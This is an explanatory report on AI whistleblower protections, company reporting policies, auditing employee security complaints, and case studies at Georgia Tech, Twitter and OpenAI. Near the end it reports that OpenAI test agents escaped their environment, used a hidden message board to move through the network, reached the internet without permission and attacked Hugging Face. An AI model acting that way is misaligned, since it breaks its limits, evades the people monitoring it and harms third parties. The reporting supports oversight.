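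Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported on November 26 that neither the House version nor a larger package with support for AI whistleblowers had reached a markup, the stage at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. At the start of December 2026, employees could not rely on the Act. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, has proposed federal AI whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

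The bill would suit security complaints much better than SB 53 does, because it has a separate category for AI security vulnerabilities, and an employee reporting one would not have to predict how many people might die. Legal 500 describes these vulnerabilities as failures or lapses that may lead to the theft or hacking of certain AI technology, or its acquisition by foreign entities.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AIWI analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), lists the bill's other advantages. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who take concerns to a supervisor, a regulator or any member of Congress. A worker who won a case could get their job back, with double back pay and compensation. Companies could not use a non-disclosure agreement to remove these rights.

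Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want several changes. To be protected when reporting a danger to public safety, an employee would also have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond". The bill doesn't define that phrase, so a company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new policy document, and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill also wouldn't protect many independent evaluators who test a company's models but don't work for it, and it wouldn't cover reports of violations of state AI laws such as SB 53.

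A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Three security problems under these laws

The table applies these laws to three problems an employee might report. The answers are estimates, since much depends on the facts and courts have had little time to interpret the new provisions.

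| Problem | SB 53, as a catastrophic danger | California law, as a violation | EU law | S.1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Possibly | Yes, if the company broke its framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk | Probably | Very likely |
| Unpatched customer-data flaw | No | Yes, if the flaw may break a privacy or consumer law | Probably | Only if it may break a federal law |
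| Excessive staff access to code | Rarely | Only if the access breaks a binding commitment or another law | Uncertain | Probably |

**Stolen weights.** An engineer discovers that an intruder copied a model's weights and that managers have decided to tell nobody. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so it can cover poor protection of the weights. If the company's tests showed that the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the engineer would have a good argument that the theft created a catastrophic risk.

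The case would be weaker if a rival stole the weights to save on training costs. The developer might lose more than $1 billion, but the loss would come from the copying, not from anything the model did. The engineer could still report that the company had broken its published security commitments. The managers' silence might be legal in California if nobody was hurt, but in Europe the Code of Practice would require a signatory to report the theft.

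**An unpatched customer-data flaw.** A chatbot sometimes shows one customer's files to another, and managers have postponed the repair for four months to launch a new feature. The flaw endangers customers but almost certainly could not kill 50 people, so SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger does not apply.

Privacy law can fill the gap. California requires businesses to protect residents' personal information with reasonable security. An engineer with reasonable cause to believe that the delay violates this duty could therefore use section 1102.5. The report should identify the data involved, how long managers have known about the flaw and what the company has promised customers. A complaint that "security is bad" would give a court much less reason to find that the engineer suspected a violation. EU law is more direct because the Whistleblower Directive covered data protection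 and network security before the AI Act existed.

**Excessive staff access to code.** Hundreds of employees can open repositories they don't need for their work. This resembles the complaint about OpenAI's code that Reuters reported, and it is the hardest of the three problems to fit into existing law. No general rule limits how many people may read a company's code. An engineer who wanted to use SB 53's catastrophic-danger provision would have to explain how the access could lead to theft, then to misuse of a model, and then to mass casualties. Each step may be plausible, but a judge could easily decide that the danger was not "specific".

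The engineer would do better to compare the access with what the company has promised. If the company says in its published framework that staff can reach unreleased weights only when their work requires it, but the code contains passwords that open the weight storage, the company may be violating SB 53. If the code gives no route to the weights, this argument fails. Even if the company made a poor decision that exposes years of research, the law might still let it dismiss the engineer for complaining.

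S.1792 would probably cover this complaint, because broad access is a lapse that may lead to theft. This is one of the best arguments for the bill. Employees can often see a weak control long before anyone can show what harm it will cause, so a law that required evidence of a catastrophe would protect them too late.

### When securities or fraud law may help

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, and Gitau and colleagues note that it now extends to subsidiaries and to contractors' employees. An employee might be able to use this law if a public company told investors that it strictly limited access to its models while executives knew that it didn't, but weak controls alone would not be enough.

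SEC rules also forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. The anonymous 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on rules of this kind. However, AIWI warns that under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect someone who has told only the company. An engineer with evidence of securities fraud should speak to a lawyer before telling a manager, since a report to the SEC may have to come first.

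The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and receive a share of any money recovered. A company that lied about the security of an AI system it sold to a federal agency might be liable. Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The three-page policy covered contractors and offered an anonymous channel that allowed replies. But it gave a central role to the legal team, which would also defend the company if an employee sued. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest and noted that most of OpenAI's staff could lose valuable future payouts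 if the company dismissed them.

OpenAI's 13-page 2026 revision gives the compliance team the coordinating role and makes AI safety concerns a separate category, with examples such as gaps in testing. OpenAI also promises to check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing a case of retaliation, harassment or discrimination. This is useful because retaliation may not start until the investigation is over.

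In its preliminary assessment, AIWI judged that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The count is hard to interpret because a partial improvement scores the same as a complete one. For instance, AIWI counts the compliance team's larger role as progress, but finds it unclear how independent that team is from lawyers and executives. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations, so AIWI can't take credit for all the changes.

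Several of SB 53's requirements are missing from the policy. The policy commits OpenAI to an update within 30 days but not to one every month, and AIWI found no promise of quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do both in practice, and the law applies whether or not the policy mentions it, but an employee who reads only the policy might not know to ask for a second update. AIWI also lists the yearly notice of employees' rights as missing, but the law lets a company instead display permanent notices at work and send equivalent notice to new and remote staff.

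The missing appeals process is probably a bigger problem for security complaints. If compliance staff closed a complaint about broad access to the code, an engineer who disagreed would have no published way to take the matter to the board's safety committee. AIWI also found that only the appendix for EU staff has rules on consent to share a reporter's identity.

Anthropic published a policy after OpenAI did. According to AIWI, it covers failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. That is narrower than OpenAI's policy, which covers suspected violations of the law and the employee handbook. Anthropic's policy would probably cover a report about stolen weights if the company had broken its own security rules, but probably not a report about a customer-data flaw, which staff may be able to report internally in other ways.

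In January 2026 AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. It considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, although it had not seen those three companies' policies to compare. Neither OpenAI's old policy nor its new one commits it to publishing how many reports it receives or how they are resolved. Without that information, employees can judge the channel only by its written promises and by what happened to colleagues who used it.

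A promise not to retaliate may also be difficult to enforce. AIWI points out that most US technology companies employ people at will, and so can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that an internal policy doesn't normally create a legal right. Retaliation is a greater threat to employees who could also lose equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage. Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to protect equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether existing remedies cover shares employees have yet to earn.

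### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to let every employee decide what to publish. Executives "rightly fear" that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, according to Transformer's article. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company can't undo a leak once a rival has read it. An employee can also be mistaken or have a grudge, and the company can't easily defend itself in public without revealing more secrets.

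Security reports can also help attackers. A memo that lists which repositories lack access controls, which passwords are old and which alarms nobody monitors would be as useful to a thief as to an auditor. If a newspaper published it before the company had fixed the problems, the whistleblower could cause the theft they wanted to prevent.

These arguments against publishing technical details are strong, but they apply only weakly to telling a regulator, and US law already treats the two differently. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who complains about lawful but excessive access to code may not be protected, since there may be no violation to report.

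As with jailbreaks, a company can keep the details of a report secret without hiding that the report exists. OpenAI could state that it received 12 reports about access controls in a year, confirmed seven and fixed five, without telling an attacker where to look. The need for secrecy doesn't justify agreements that stop former employees from criticizing the company in general terms.

An employee can reduce the risk by giving different people different amounts of detail. The security team needs the file names and access lists. A regulator may need them too, and the employee should ask for a secure way to send them. Directors mainly need to know what is exposed, for how long and who declined to fix it. If the employee speaks to a journalist, they could describe the weakness and the company's response but leave out anything that would help someone exploit it. They should get legal advice first,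 because they may still lose their job even if they leave those details out.

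## Auditing an employee's claim about weak security

An employee who reports weak security has often noticed a practice that has gone on for months, such as managers granting access to anyone who asks. An auditor can't check this with a single test attack, because the result would only show what an intruder can reach now, not what people could reach months earlier. If the attack fails, someone may have recently tightened the settings.

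Most of the evidence belongs to the organization the employee has accused. Its administrators run the systems that record who has access, and may be able to change or delete those records. The audit can also endanger the employee, because if an investigator suddenly asks for one obscure file, the few people who knew about it may guess who complained.

### What the ISO guidance asks for

*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 37002, divides the handling of such reports into receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. The guideline sets no requirements. Speeki, a company that sells assessments against it, notes that it uses "should" rather than "shall" throughout and that organizations can't get certified to it.

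ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, so a careless practice can count as wrongdoing even if it is legal. This definition suits security complaints better than OpenAI's policy, which has no good procedure for a complaint about access that the rules permit.

The guideline also distinguishes an investigation, which establishes whether wrongdoing occurred and how far it went, from an audit, which compares evidence with set criteria. A complaint about excessive access may need both an audit, to establish who had access and whether they should have had it, and an investigation, to establish which managers knew. Starting with the audit is usually better, because an auditor can read a list of permissions without anyone having to admit fault.

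### Before anyone tests the claim

Whoever receives the report should keep the employee's exact words and note the dates, the systems involved and how the employee knows each fact. "I opened the folder on May 3" is much easier to check than "everyone can get in". Whistlelink's *Guidance for Assessing Reports of Wrongdoings* (2023) is a triage checklist that covers whether the information is first-hand or hearsay and whether anyone has reported the problem before.

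The company should then look for immediate danger. If the employee reports that a former colleague's password still works, someone should disable it that day, after saving a copy of the account's permissions and recent activity. Saving the copy takes a few minutes, and disabling the password first may destroy the evidence. Whistlelink's checklist also includes possible media interest. That may matter to the press office, but it doesn't affect how easily a thief could get in, so it is a poor reason to prioritize a report.

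ISO's *Internal investigations of organizations* (2023), a companion guideline, advises investigators to identify early where the evidence is and whether any key witness is about to leave. For a complaint about access, the evidence includes current permissions, the history of changes to them, activity logs, support tickets and messages. Investigators should preserve logs quickly because many systems delete them automatically. If a company keeps 90 days of logs and takes three weeks to start preserving them, it loses the oldest three weeks of the logs it had when the complaint arrived. Someone outside the accused team should make the copies and calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

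The investigator should also come from outside the reporting line of the people accused. Under the companion guideline, managers with a conflict of interest should let the next level up appoint the investigator, and the company can hire someone from outside. If the complaint is about the head of security, even an honest engineer on the security team can't run the audit. The executive who refused the security team's budget may also be a bad choice.

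The investigator has to turn the complaint into statements that evidence could prove wrong. "Security here is a mess" is too vague to test, but "On March 1, contractors could open the folder of unreleased models" can be tested because it names a group, a place and a date. ISO's companion guideline suggests asking the whistleblower for more detail where possible before deciding whether to hold a full investigation. Many vague complaints probably need only one such conversation.

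### Protecting the reporter's identity

ISO's whistleblowing guideline distinguishes confidential reports from anonymous ones. The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's name but normally shares it only with people who need it, while an anonymous reporter never gives a name. Confidentiality covers anything that could identify the reporter, so the investigator shouldn't quote the report to managers or mention a meeting that only four people attended.

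An investigator can hide the source of a complaint by asking for more than the audit needs. If the complaint is about one code repository, the investigator can request the permissions for all 40 repositories and ask several teams the same questions. This takes longer and gives the investigator more sensitive data to protect, but it makes the reporter much harder to identify. The investigator should interview the reporter along with their colleagues, even though the reporter has already given their account, because leaving them out could reveal that they made the complaint.

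The investigator can decline to say what prompted the audit. If the investigator falsely called it a routine review and managers found out, they would have a reason to doubt everything else the investigator told them.

Speeki recommends separating the people who investigate from those who protect the reporter. A colleague can then pass questions between the investigator and the reporter, so the investigator may not need the reporter's name. Follow-up questions take longer, but the delay matters little if most of the evidence comes from computer records.

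Sometimes only two people could have known about a problem, so almost any test of the claim would expose the reporter. The company should explain this to the reporter and ask how they want to proceed. If the danger to other people is serious, the company may have to act over the reporter's objection, but it should first warn the reporter and arrange protection.

ISO 37002 lists revealing a whistleblower's identity among the harms that companies should prevent. Its definition of "detrimental conduct" also includes failing to take reasonable care, so a careless investigator can harm a whistleblower in this sense without meaning to retaliate.

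### A worked example: "too many staff can reach sensitive research"

Suppose an AI company with 1,200 employees receives this complaint. The auditor must first decide what "sensitive" means. With help from a researcher outside the accused team, the auditor chooses three repositories: unreleased training methods, the code that controls the storage of model weights, and unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities. They write down this definition before seeing any list of accounts, so nobody can adjust it to get the answer they want.

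They also define a person as needing access if their current assignments require them to open the files at least once every three months. Engineers who might need the files in an emergency can receive temporary access, so they don't count as needing permanent access.

The auditor lists the accounts and their permissions by exporting them directly from the system instead of asking the accused team for a spreadsheet. The export has to include people who get access through a group, or through a group inside another group, and administrators who could grant themselves access. It should also cover automated programs whose passwords staff can read. To check that the export is complete, the auditor looks in it for several accounts already known to have access. In this example, 600 people can open at least one of the three repositories.

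Checking whether all 600 people with access need it for their work could take weeks, so the auditor picks 120 at random. The auditor uses project records rather than job titles, because two "research engineers" may work on unrelated projects. Of the 120 people, 36 need access, 72 don't and 12 are unclear. An estimated 60% therefore don't need access, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 68%, or roughly 310 to 410 of the 600.

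A random sample can easily miss a few very dangerous accounts, such as those of former employees. The auditor should therefore also compare the whole list of accounts with personnel records of people who have left, and check every administrator individually.

The auditor checks the company's 90 days of logs to see who used their access. Of the 72 people who didn't seem to need access, 58 had opened nothing, which supports the auditor's judgment. Another 11 had run a company-wide search that opened files automatically. The other three had each downloaded a full copy of a repository. They say they were helping another team, which may well be true, but the logs can't show what they did with the copies on their own computers.

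After getting written permission, the auditor creates a test account with the same access as a new sales employee and places a harmless marker file in each of the three repositories. The auditor then tries to reach the markers through direct links, internal search, shared drives and the access request form. All these routes fail for two of the repositories, but internal search displays the marker from the third. Everyone who can use the search tool, possibly all 1,200 employees, may therefore be able to read that repository, even though the list of permissions doesn't show this access.

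The test is also limited because it shows what a new sales employee can reach today, not what an engineer could reach in March. Even if every route had failed, the 600 people on the list would still have had their access.

### Why the absence of misuse doesn't refute the claim

The employee's complaint is about what people could access, so it can be correct even if the company truthfully replies that nobody has stolen anything.

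A clean log is weak evidence that access is properly limited, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a thief has a 0.2% chance per year of taking over any given employee's account, independent of the others. With 600 accounts that can open the repositories, there is about a 70% chance of at least one takeover in a year. If the company limited access to the 180 people who appear to need it, based on the sample, the chance would fall to about 30%. But even with 600 accounts, there is about a 74% chance of no takeover in a given 90-day period, so an auditor should expect a clean log most of the time even if access is badly excessive.

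The actual rate of misuse would be hard to estimate, and some thefts leave no obvious trace. A lack of evidence of misuse is a weak reason to delay repairs, though such evidence would make them more urgent.

### Letting those responsible answer

Before reaching a finding, the auditor should show the responsible managers the factual results, but not the employee's report, and ask for corrections. The managers may know that some of the 12 employees whose cases are unclear have started a new project, or that a control elsewhere reduces the risk. Speeki says that people accused in a report are entitled to be presumed innocent until the investigation ends.

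In the example, the head of research argues that open access lets researchers reuse one another's work and catch mistakes. This is a serious argument, since too much secrecy can slow research and hide errors. But the logs show that 58 of the 72 people who didn't need access hadn't opened any files in three months, so the company could remove their access with little disruption to research. The managers might have a better case for letting some of the other 14 keep theirs.

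### Four possible findings

ISO's companion guideline describes allegations as "substantiated or unsubstantiated". With only two labels, a company would have to describe a claim that the records disprove in the same way as one it couldn't check because it had deleted the records. Four findings are more informative:

- **Confirmed:** evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter supports the statement as written.
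- **Partly confirmed:** the statement is true of fewer people, fewer systems or a shorter period than the reporter claimed.
- **Refuted:** the evidence is complete enough that it would have revealed the problem, and it shows something else.
- **Undecided:** records are missing, or the evidence conflicts.

The auditor in the example might reach these findings:

| Statement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
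| More than 500 people can open sensitive research | The export lists 600 people | Confirmed |
| Most of them don't need to | 72 of 120 sampled people had no need | Confirmed |
| Any new employee can open all of it | The test account reached one repository of three | Partly confirmed |
| Somebody has misused the access | The logs show no theft but can't follow downloaded copies | Undecided |
| Managers rejected a request to restrict access last year | A ticket shows that they approved it, but nobody carried it out | Refuted |

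The last statement is false, but the employee had a reasonable basis for it because they had asked for a change and seen nothing happen. The error doesn't affect the main complaint, which the first two findings support. If a complete export had listed 190 people, nearly all of those sampled had needed access, and the test account had reached nothing, the auditor should have called the main complaint refuted.

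"More likely than not" is a sensible standard of proof for findings about a control, because a permission removed by mistake is usually easy to restore. A company should want stronger evidence before it disciplines a manager. The written finding should give the date of the export, the size of the sample and any records the auditor couldn't get, so that someone else can check the work.

### Tracking repairs and retaliation

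The company should give each repair an owner and a deadline, and the auditor should then export the permissions again. A drop from 600 people to 200 would be good evidence of a repair, but the number may rise again as people change jobs and keep their old access. Another export six months later would show whether the new rule is working.

Retaliation also takes time to appear. ISO 37002's examples of retaliation include dismissal, poor performance ratings, changed duties and isolation. Someone other than the reporter's manager should compare the reporter's treatment with that of similar colleagues, perhaps after one, three, six and twelve months. If the report was anonymous, the company can't do this without finding out who sent it. The company can instead keep the anonymous channel open and have someone independent review any dismissals in the affected teams.

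### Georgia Tech: comparing claims with written requirements

A lawsuit over research at the Georgia Institute of Technology shows how outside investigators can turn a broad complaint into specific allegations. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza worked on the university's cybersecurity team, so they were well placed to know which security controls it had. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), Craig managed all of the university's cybersecurity staff from 2017 until June 2022, and Koza was a principal security engineer.

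In July 2022 they sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, alleging that the university had falsely certified that it met federal security requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *Cyber False Claims Act Case Signals Escalation* (2024). Their broad claim referred to "hundreds of contracts" with the Defense Department. The government took over part of the case and focused mainly on one laboratory, the Astrolavos Lab, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025). Alston & Bird still calls the government's complaint "far more expansive". Both descriptions can be true, because the government looked at fewer places but alleged more specific failures there.

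The investigators used NIST Special Publication 800-171, a federal list of security controls, as their standard for comparison. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Files Complaint in First Cybersecurity False Claims Act Qui Tam Case* matches two of the allegations to numbered controls.

| Requirement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|
| A written system security plan (control 3.12.4) | The lab had none until at least February 2020 |
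| Antivirus software (control 3.14.2) | The lab failed to install, update or run it until December 2021 |
| An accurate security score, as a condition of winning contracts | In December 2020 the university submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist |

All three allegations are much easier to test than a claim that the university neglected security. An auditor could ask for the plan, inspect the computers and look for the system that the score described. Even if a plan exists, it may be inadequate. According to Skadden's *DOJ Enters First Intervention in Cybersecurity Qui Tam* (2024), the government said that the lab's first plan left out most of its desktops and laptops. The government also said that the university relied on measures such as a firewall instead of antivirus software on each device, and that these gave less protection. An auditor of the access complaint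 should likewise check whether an alternative control protects as well as the missing one would.

Besides the two whistleblowers, the government's complaint cites a former general manager of the university's contracting arm, who had warned that submitting the campus-wide score would be "misleading". The warning is useful support because the manager worked outside the cybersecurity team. The complaint also quotes unnamed former employees. One of them could be Koza, who was himself a former employee, so readers can't tell whether every quotation is independent of the whistleblowers.

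The government alleged that the university had taken money without providing the protection it had promised. Its case did not depend on proof that anyone had stolen data from the lab.

In May 2025 the parties told the court they had reached a tentative agreement after mediation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025). In September the contracting arm agreed to pay $875,000, of which Craig and Koza received $201,250, or 23%. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* states that the claims are only allegations and nobody has determined liability. The university told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity" (*Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025).

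A settlement like this is evidence that the government took the claims seriously, but it doesn't prove they were true. Organizations sometimes settle weak claims to avoid legal costs, and governments sometimes accept a small payment even when the evidence is strong. The case also took more than three years, which is far too long when someone could exploit a flaw immediately.

### Twitter: sworn claims without a technical finding

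Twitter fired its head of security, Peiter Zatko, in January 2022. He then wrote a complaint alleging that executives had misled the board and regulators about security. The complaint reached the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Justice Department and members of Congress, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Peiter Zatko, the Twitter whistleblower, goes to Washington* (2022). Twitter replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate.

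On September 13, Zatko testified under subpoena before the Senate Judiciary Committee (Hendrix, 2022, *Transcript*). According to Dark Reading's *Key Takeaways From the Twitter Whistleblower's Testimony*, he said that about 4,000 employees, roughly half the staff, could access user data, that engineers got this access by default, and that Twitter had no logs showing what anyone did with it.

An auditor with access to Twitter's systems could have tested all three claims. The permissions list would have shown whether 4,000 was about right, and a new engineer's account would have shown what access came by default. To test the claim about logs, the auditor could have opened a record in a test account and asked Twitter's staff to find evidence of it. If they couldn't, the log was missing or incomplete. Twitter would then have had no good way to prove that employees weren't misusing the data, so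 the auditor would have had to mark the lack of logging as confirmed and misuse as undecided.

In a congressional hearing, senators can compel a witness to appear and question them in public. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2022) also sent Zatko written questions to add his answers to the formal record. Such testimony gives investigators a detailed account to check, but it can't replace an inspection of the company's permissions and logs. Twitter's general denial couldn't settle the matter either. A dated list of accounts would have been far better evidence than another statement from either side.

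### Motive, partial knowledge and honest mistakes

Zatko had an obvious reason to resent Twitter. Elon Musk could also have used his testimony to drive down the price of his $44 billion takeover, according to Fortune's *Twitter whistleblower Peiter Zatko trashed Parag Agrawal in Congress* (2022). Craig and Koza stood to receive money if their case succeeded. Managers who might lose their jobs if a complaint is confirmed also have an interest in the outcome. An investigator should record such interests, but they don't show whether a log exists or a computer has antivirus software.

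An employee's motive matters most when the employee is the only source. If an engineer says that a manager privately told them to ignore a problem, and the manager denies it, the investigator has to decide whom to believe. Any grievance the engineer has is relevant to that decision, as are messages from the time and the accuracy of the engineer's other statements. Motive is almost irrelevant to the list of 600 people in the worked example, because the auditor would have obtained the same list after a report from an employee with no grievance.

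Partial knowledge is probably a more common problem than dishonesty. An engineer may see that everyone on their team can open a folder and assume that the whole company can. They may not know that its files are decoys, or that another control stops people from copying them. But they may also underestimate the problem, for instance if they know who has permission to open a folder but not that a search tool shows its contents to everyone else.

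Under ISO 37002, a whistleblower must reasonably believe the information is true when they report it, meaning that another person in the same circumstances would believe it too. A report can meet this standard and still be wrong. The company should explain the finding to the employee, without revealing other people's private information, and thank them for raising the issue. If it punishes honest mistakes, employees will wait until they are certain, and many can't become certain without opening files they aren't allowed to see.

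Some reporters will already have opened those files. ISO 37002 allows a company to deal with a whistleblower's own misconduct if it is unrelated to their role in whistleblowing, but an unauthorized search for evidence is related to that role. A fair test is how the company treated other employees who opened the same files. If it ignored the three people in the example who downloaded whole repositories, it would struggle to justify firing the employee who reported that such downloads were possible.

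## Warnings and outside reports at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Most of what the public knows about security warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from journalists. They can interview employees and read leaked messages, but they can't export a company's access records, so their stories seldom settle a claim as an audit could. Other evidence comes from outside researchers, who broke into both companies in 2026, and from OpenAI, which published its own account of a serious failure that summer. Together, these sources give a rough idea of which warnings were accurate.

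### The 2023 intrusion and the Aschenbrenner memo

By April 2023, an outsider had got into the internal messaging system OpenAI employees used to discuss their work. OpenAI told its staff and board that month, but not the public or the FBI. Digital Trends reports that the company considered telling them unnecessary because the hacker had stolen no user or partner data. OpenAI also believed the hacker was one person with no ties to a foreign power. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*).

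Whether customer data was lost is a reasonable test for warning customers but a poor one for telling the FBI, because a foreign government would probably be more interested in how OpenAI builds its models than in customers' chats.

OpenAI has since said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The Reuters story on NDTV also reports that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If both are true, every employee could read those details, which is close to what some staff were complaining about.

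Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher at the time, later called the intrusion a "major security incident", according to TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three people told Reuters that he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion.

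OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The company told the New York Times that his memo to the board had nothing to do with the dismissal, and The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists, according to Morris. But in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending the memo and later told him it was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a planning document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive details.

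The two accounts could both be partly true. OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about the document and also treated Aschenbrenner more harshly because of the memo. The company's records of the warning and the dismissal would be much better evidence than either side's summary.

The intrusion showed that an outsider could get into OpenAI's Slack, but there is no public evidence that the hacker worked for China. The title of Aschenbrenner's memo makes a claim about what China had already obtained, and the intrusion doesn't support that claim.

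### Employees' warnings about code and test tools

Other employees had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's launch. The five people who described OpenAI's single code repository to Reuters said that staff had complained to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns. The five also described concerns that a determined person could find important information in research documents on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of the sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, according to NDTV.

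The repository may have become riskier without any change to its permissions. Its code was so dense and complicated that a thief might once have given up, but AI agents can now search that much code. An access rule that was tolerable in 2022 could therefore be reckless in 2026, and managers who had dismissed the complaint would have had good reason to reconsider it.

OpenAI replied that the repository contains only part of its code and doesn't include the critical details of its models or the model weights. If so, a thief who copied it would not have a working copy of GPT-5. But the employees had complained about how many projects the code revealed, which OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict.

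In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A judge granted him bail in November, according to The Hacker News (2026), and he has not yet stood trial. Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the device didn't surprise them. Even if true, the allegations only partly support the earlier warnings. An engineer probably didn't need access to documents about executives' travel plans, but tighter limits on access to code wouldn't have prevented someone from hiding a recorder in a conference room.

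OpenAI seems to have taken security more seriously from the summer of 2026. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August. In November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced a security "sprint" with outside researchers and higher bounty rewards (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Moving so many engineers suggests that OpenAI's leaders had come to agree that its defenses were too weak, but it doesn't show that they agreed with any particular employee.

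### Emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story republished by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. A company spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously, but recognizes "a need to move faster".

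OpenAI's own technical report supports much of the employees' concern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the sequence:

- About a month before the end of June, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network.
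- The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

This is the best-supported of the employees' warnings, because the company's own account shows that its monitoring failed. But more monitoring might not have prevented the attack, because the tool raised an alarm in June and people decided to let the test continue. If pressure to release models on time influenced that decision, the executives' reply to the emails is more relevant than the number of alarms, but neither news report establishes that it did.

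Outside reviewers haven't answered this question either. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the attack, but only the events from July 7 to July 13, so their 91-page analysis doesn't cover the June alert or the emails. A review of how OpenAI handled the warnings would have needed to cover events from months earlier.

### Two outside reports to OpenAI

Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI*, on July 25 the firm's three researchers combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. They took over several employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository. The work took less than 72 hours with help from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. To prove what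 they could do, they submitted a harmless proposal to change the code, then stopped.

Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. The company limited the forum's permissions and canceled all its existing login tokens, the digital passes that keep people signed in. In Slack messages that the New York Times saw, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized.

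OpenAI reasonably objected to the method, because its bounty program didn't cover tests of the forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. When OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on September 1, it said the award recognized the finding in its own systems and "not the actions against Discourse", according to The Hacker News. Still, OpenAI was responsible for the weakness in the login system, and a criminal would have ignored the program's scope.

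Hacktron's award equals the old reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, an example OpenAI later gave. OpenAI may therefore have paid for an ordinary account takeover and added nothing for the access to its code. Hacktron was also paid before the higher rewards took effect in November.

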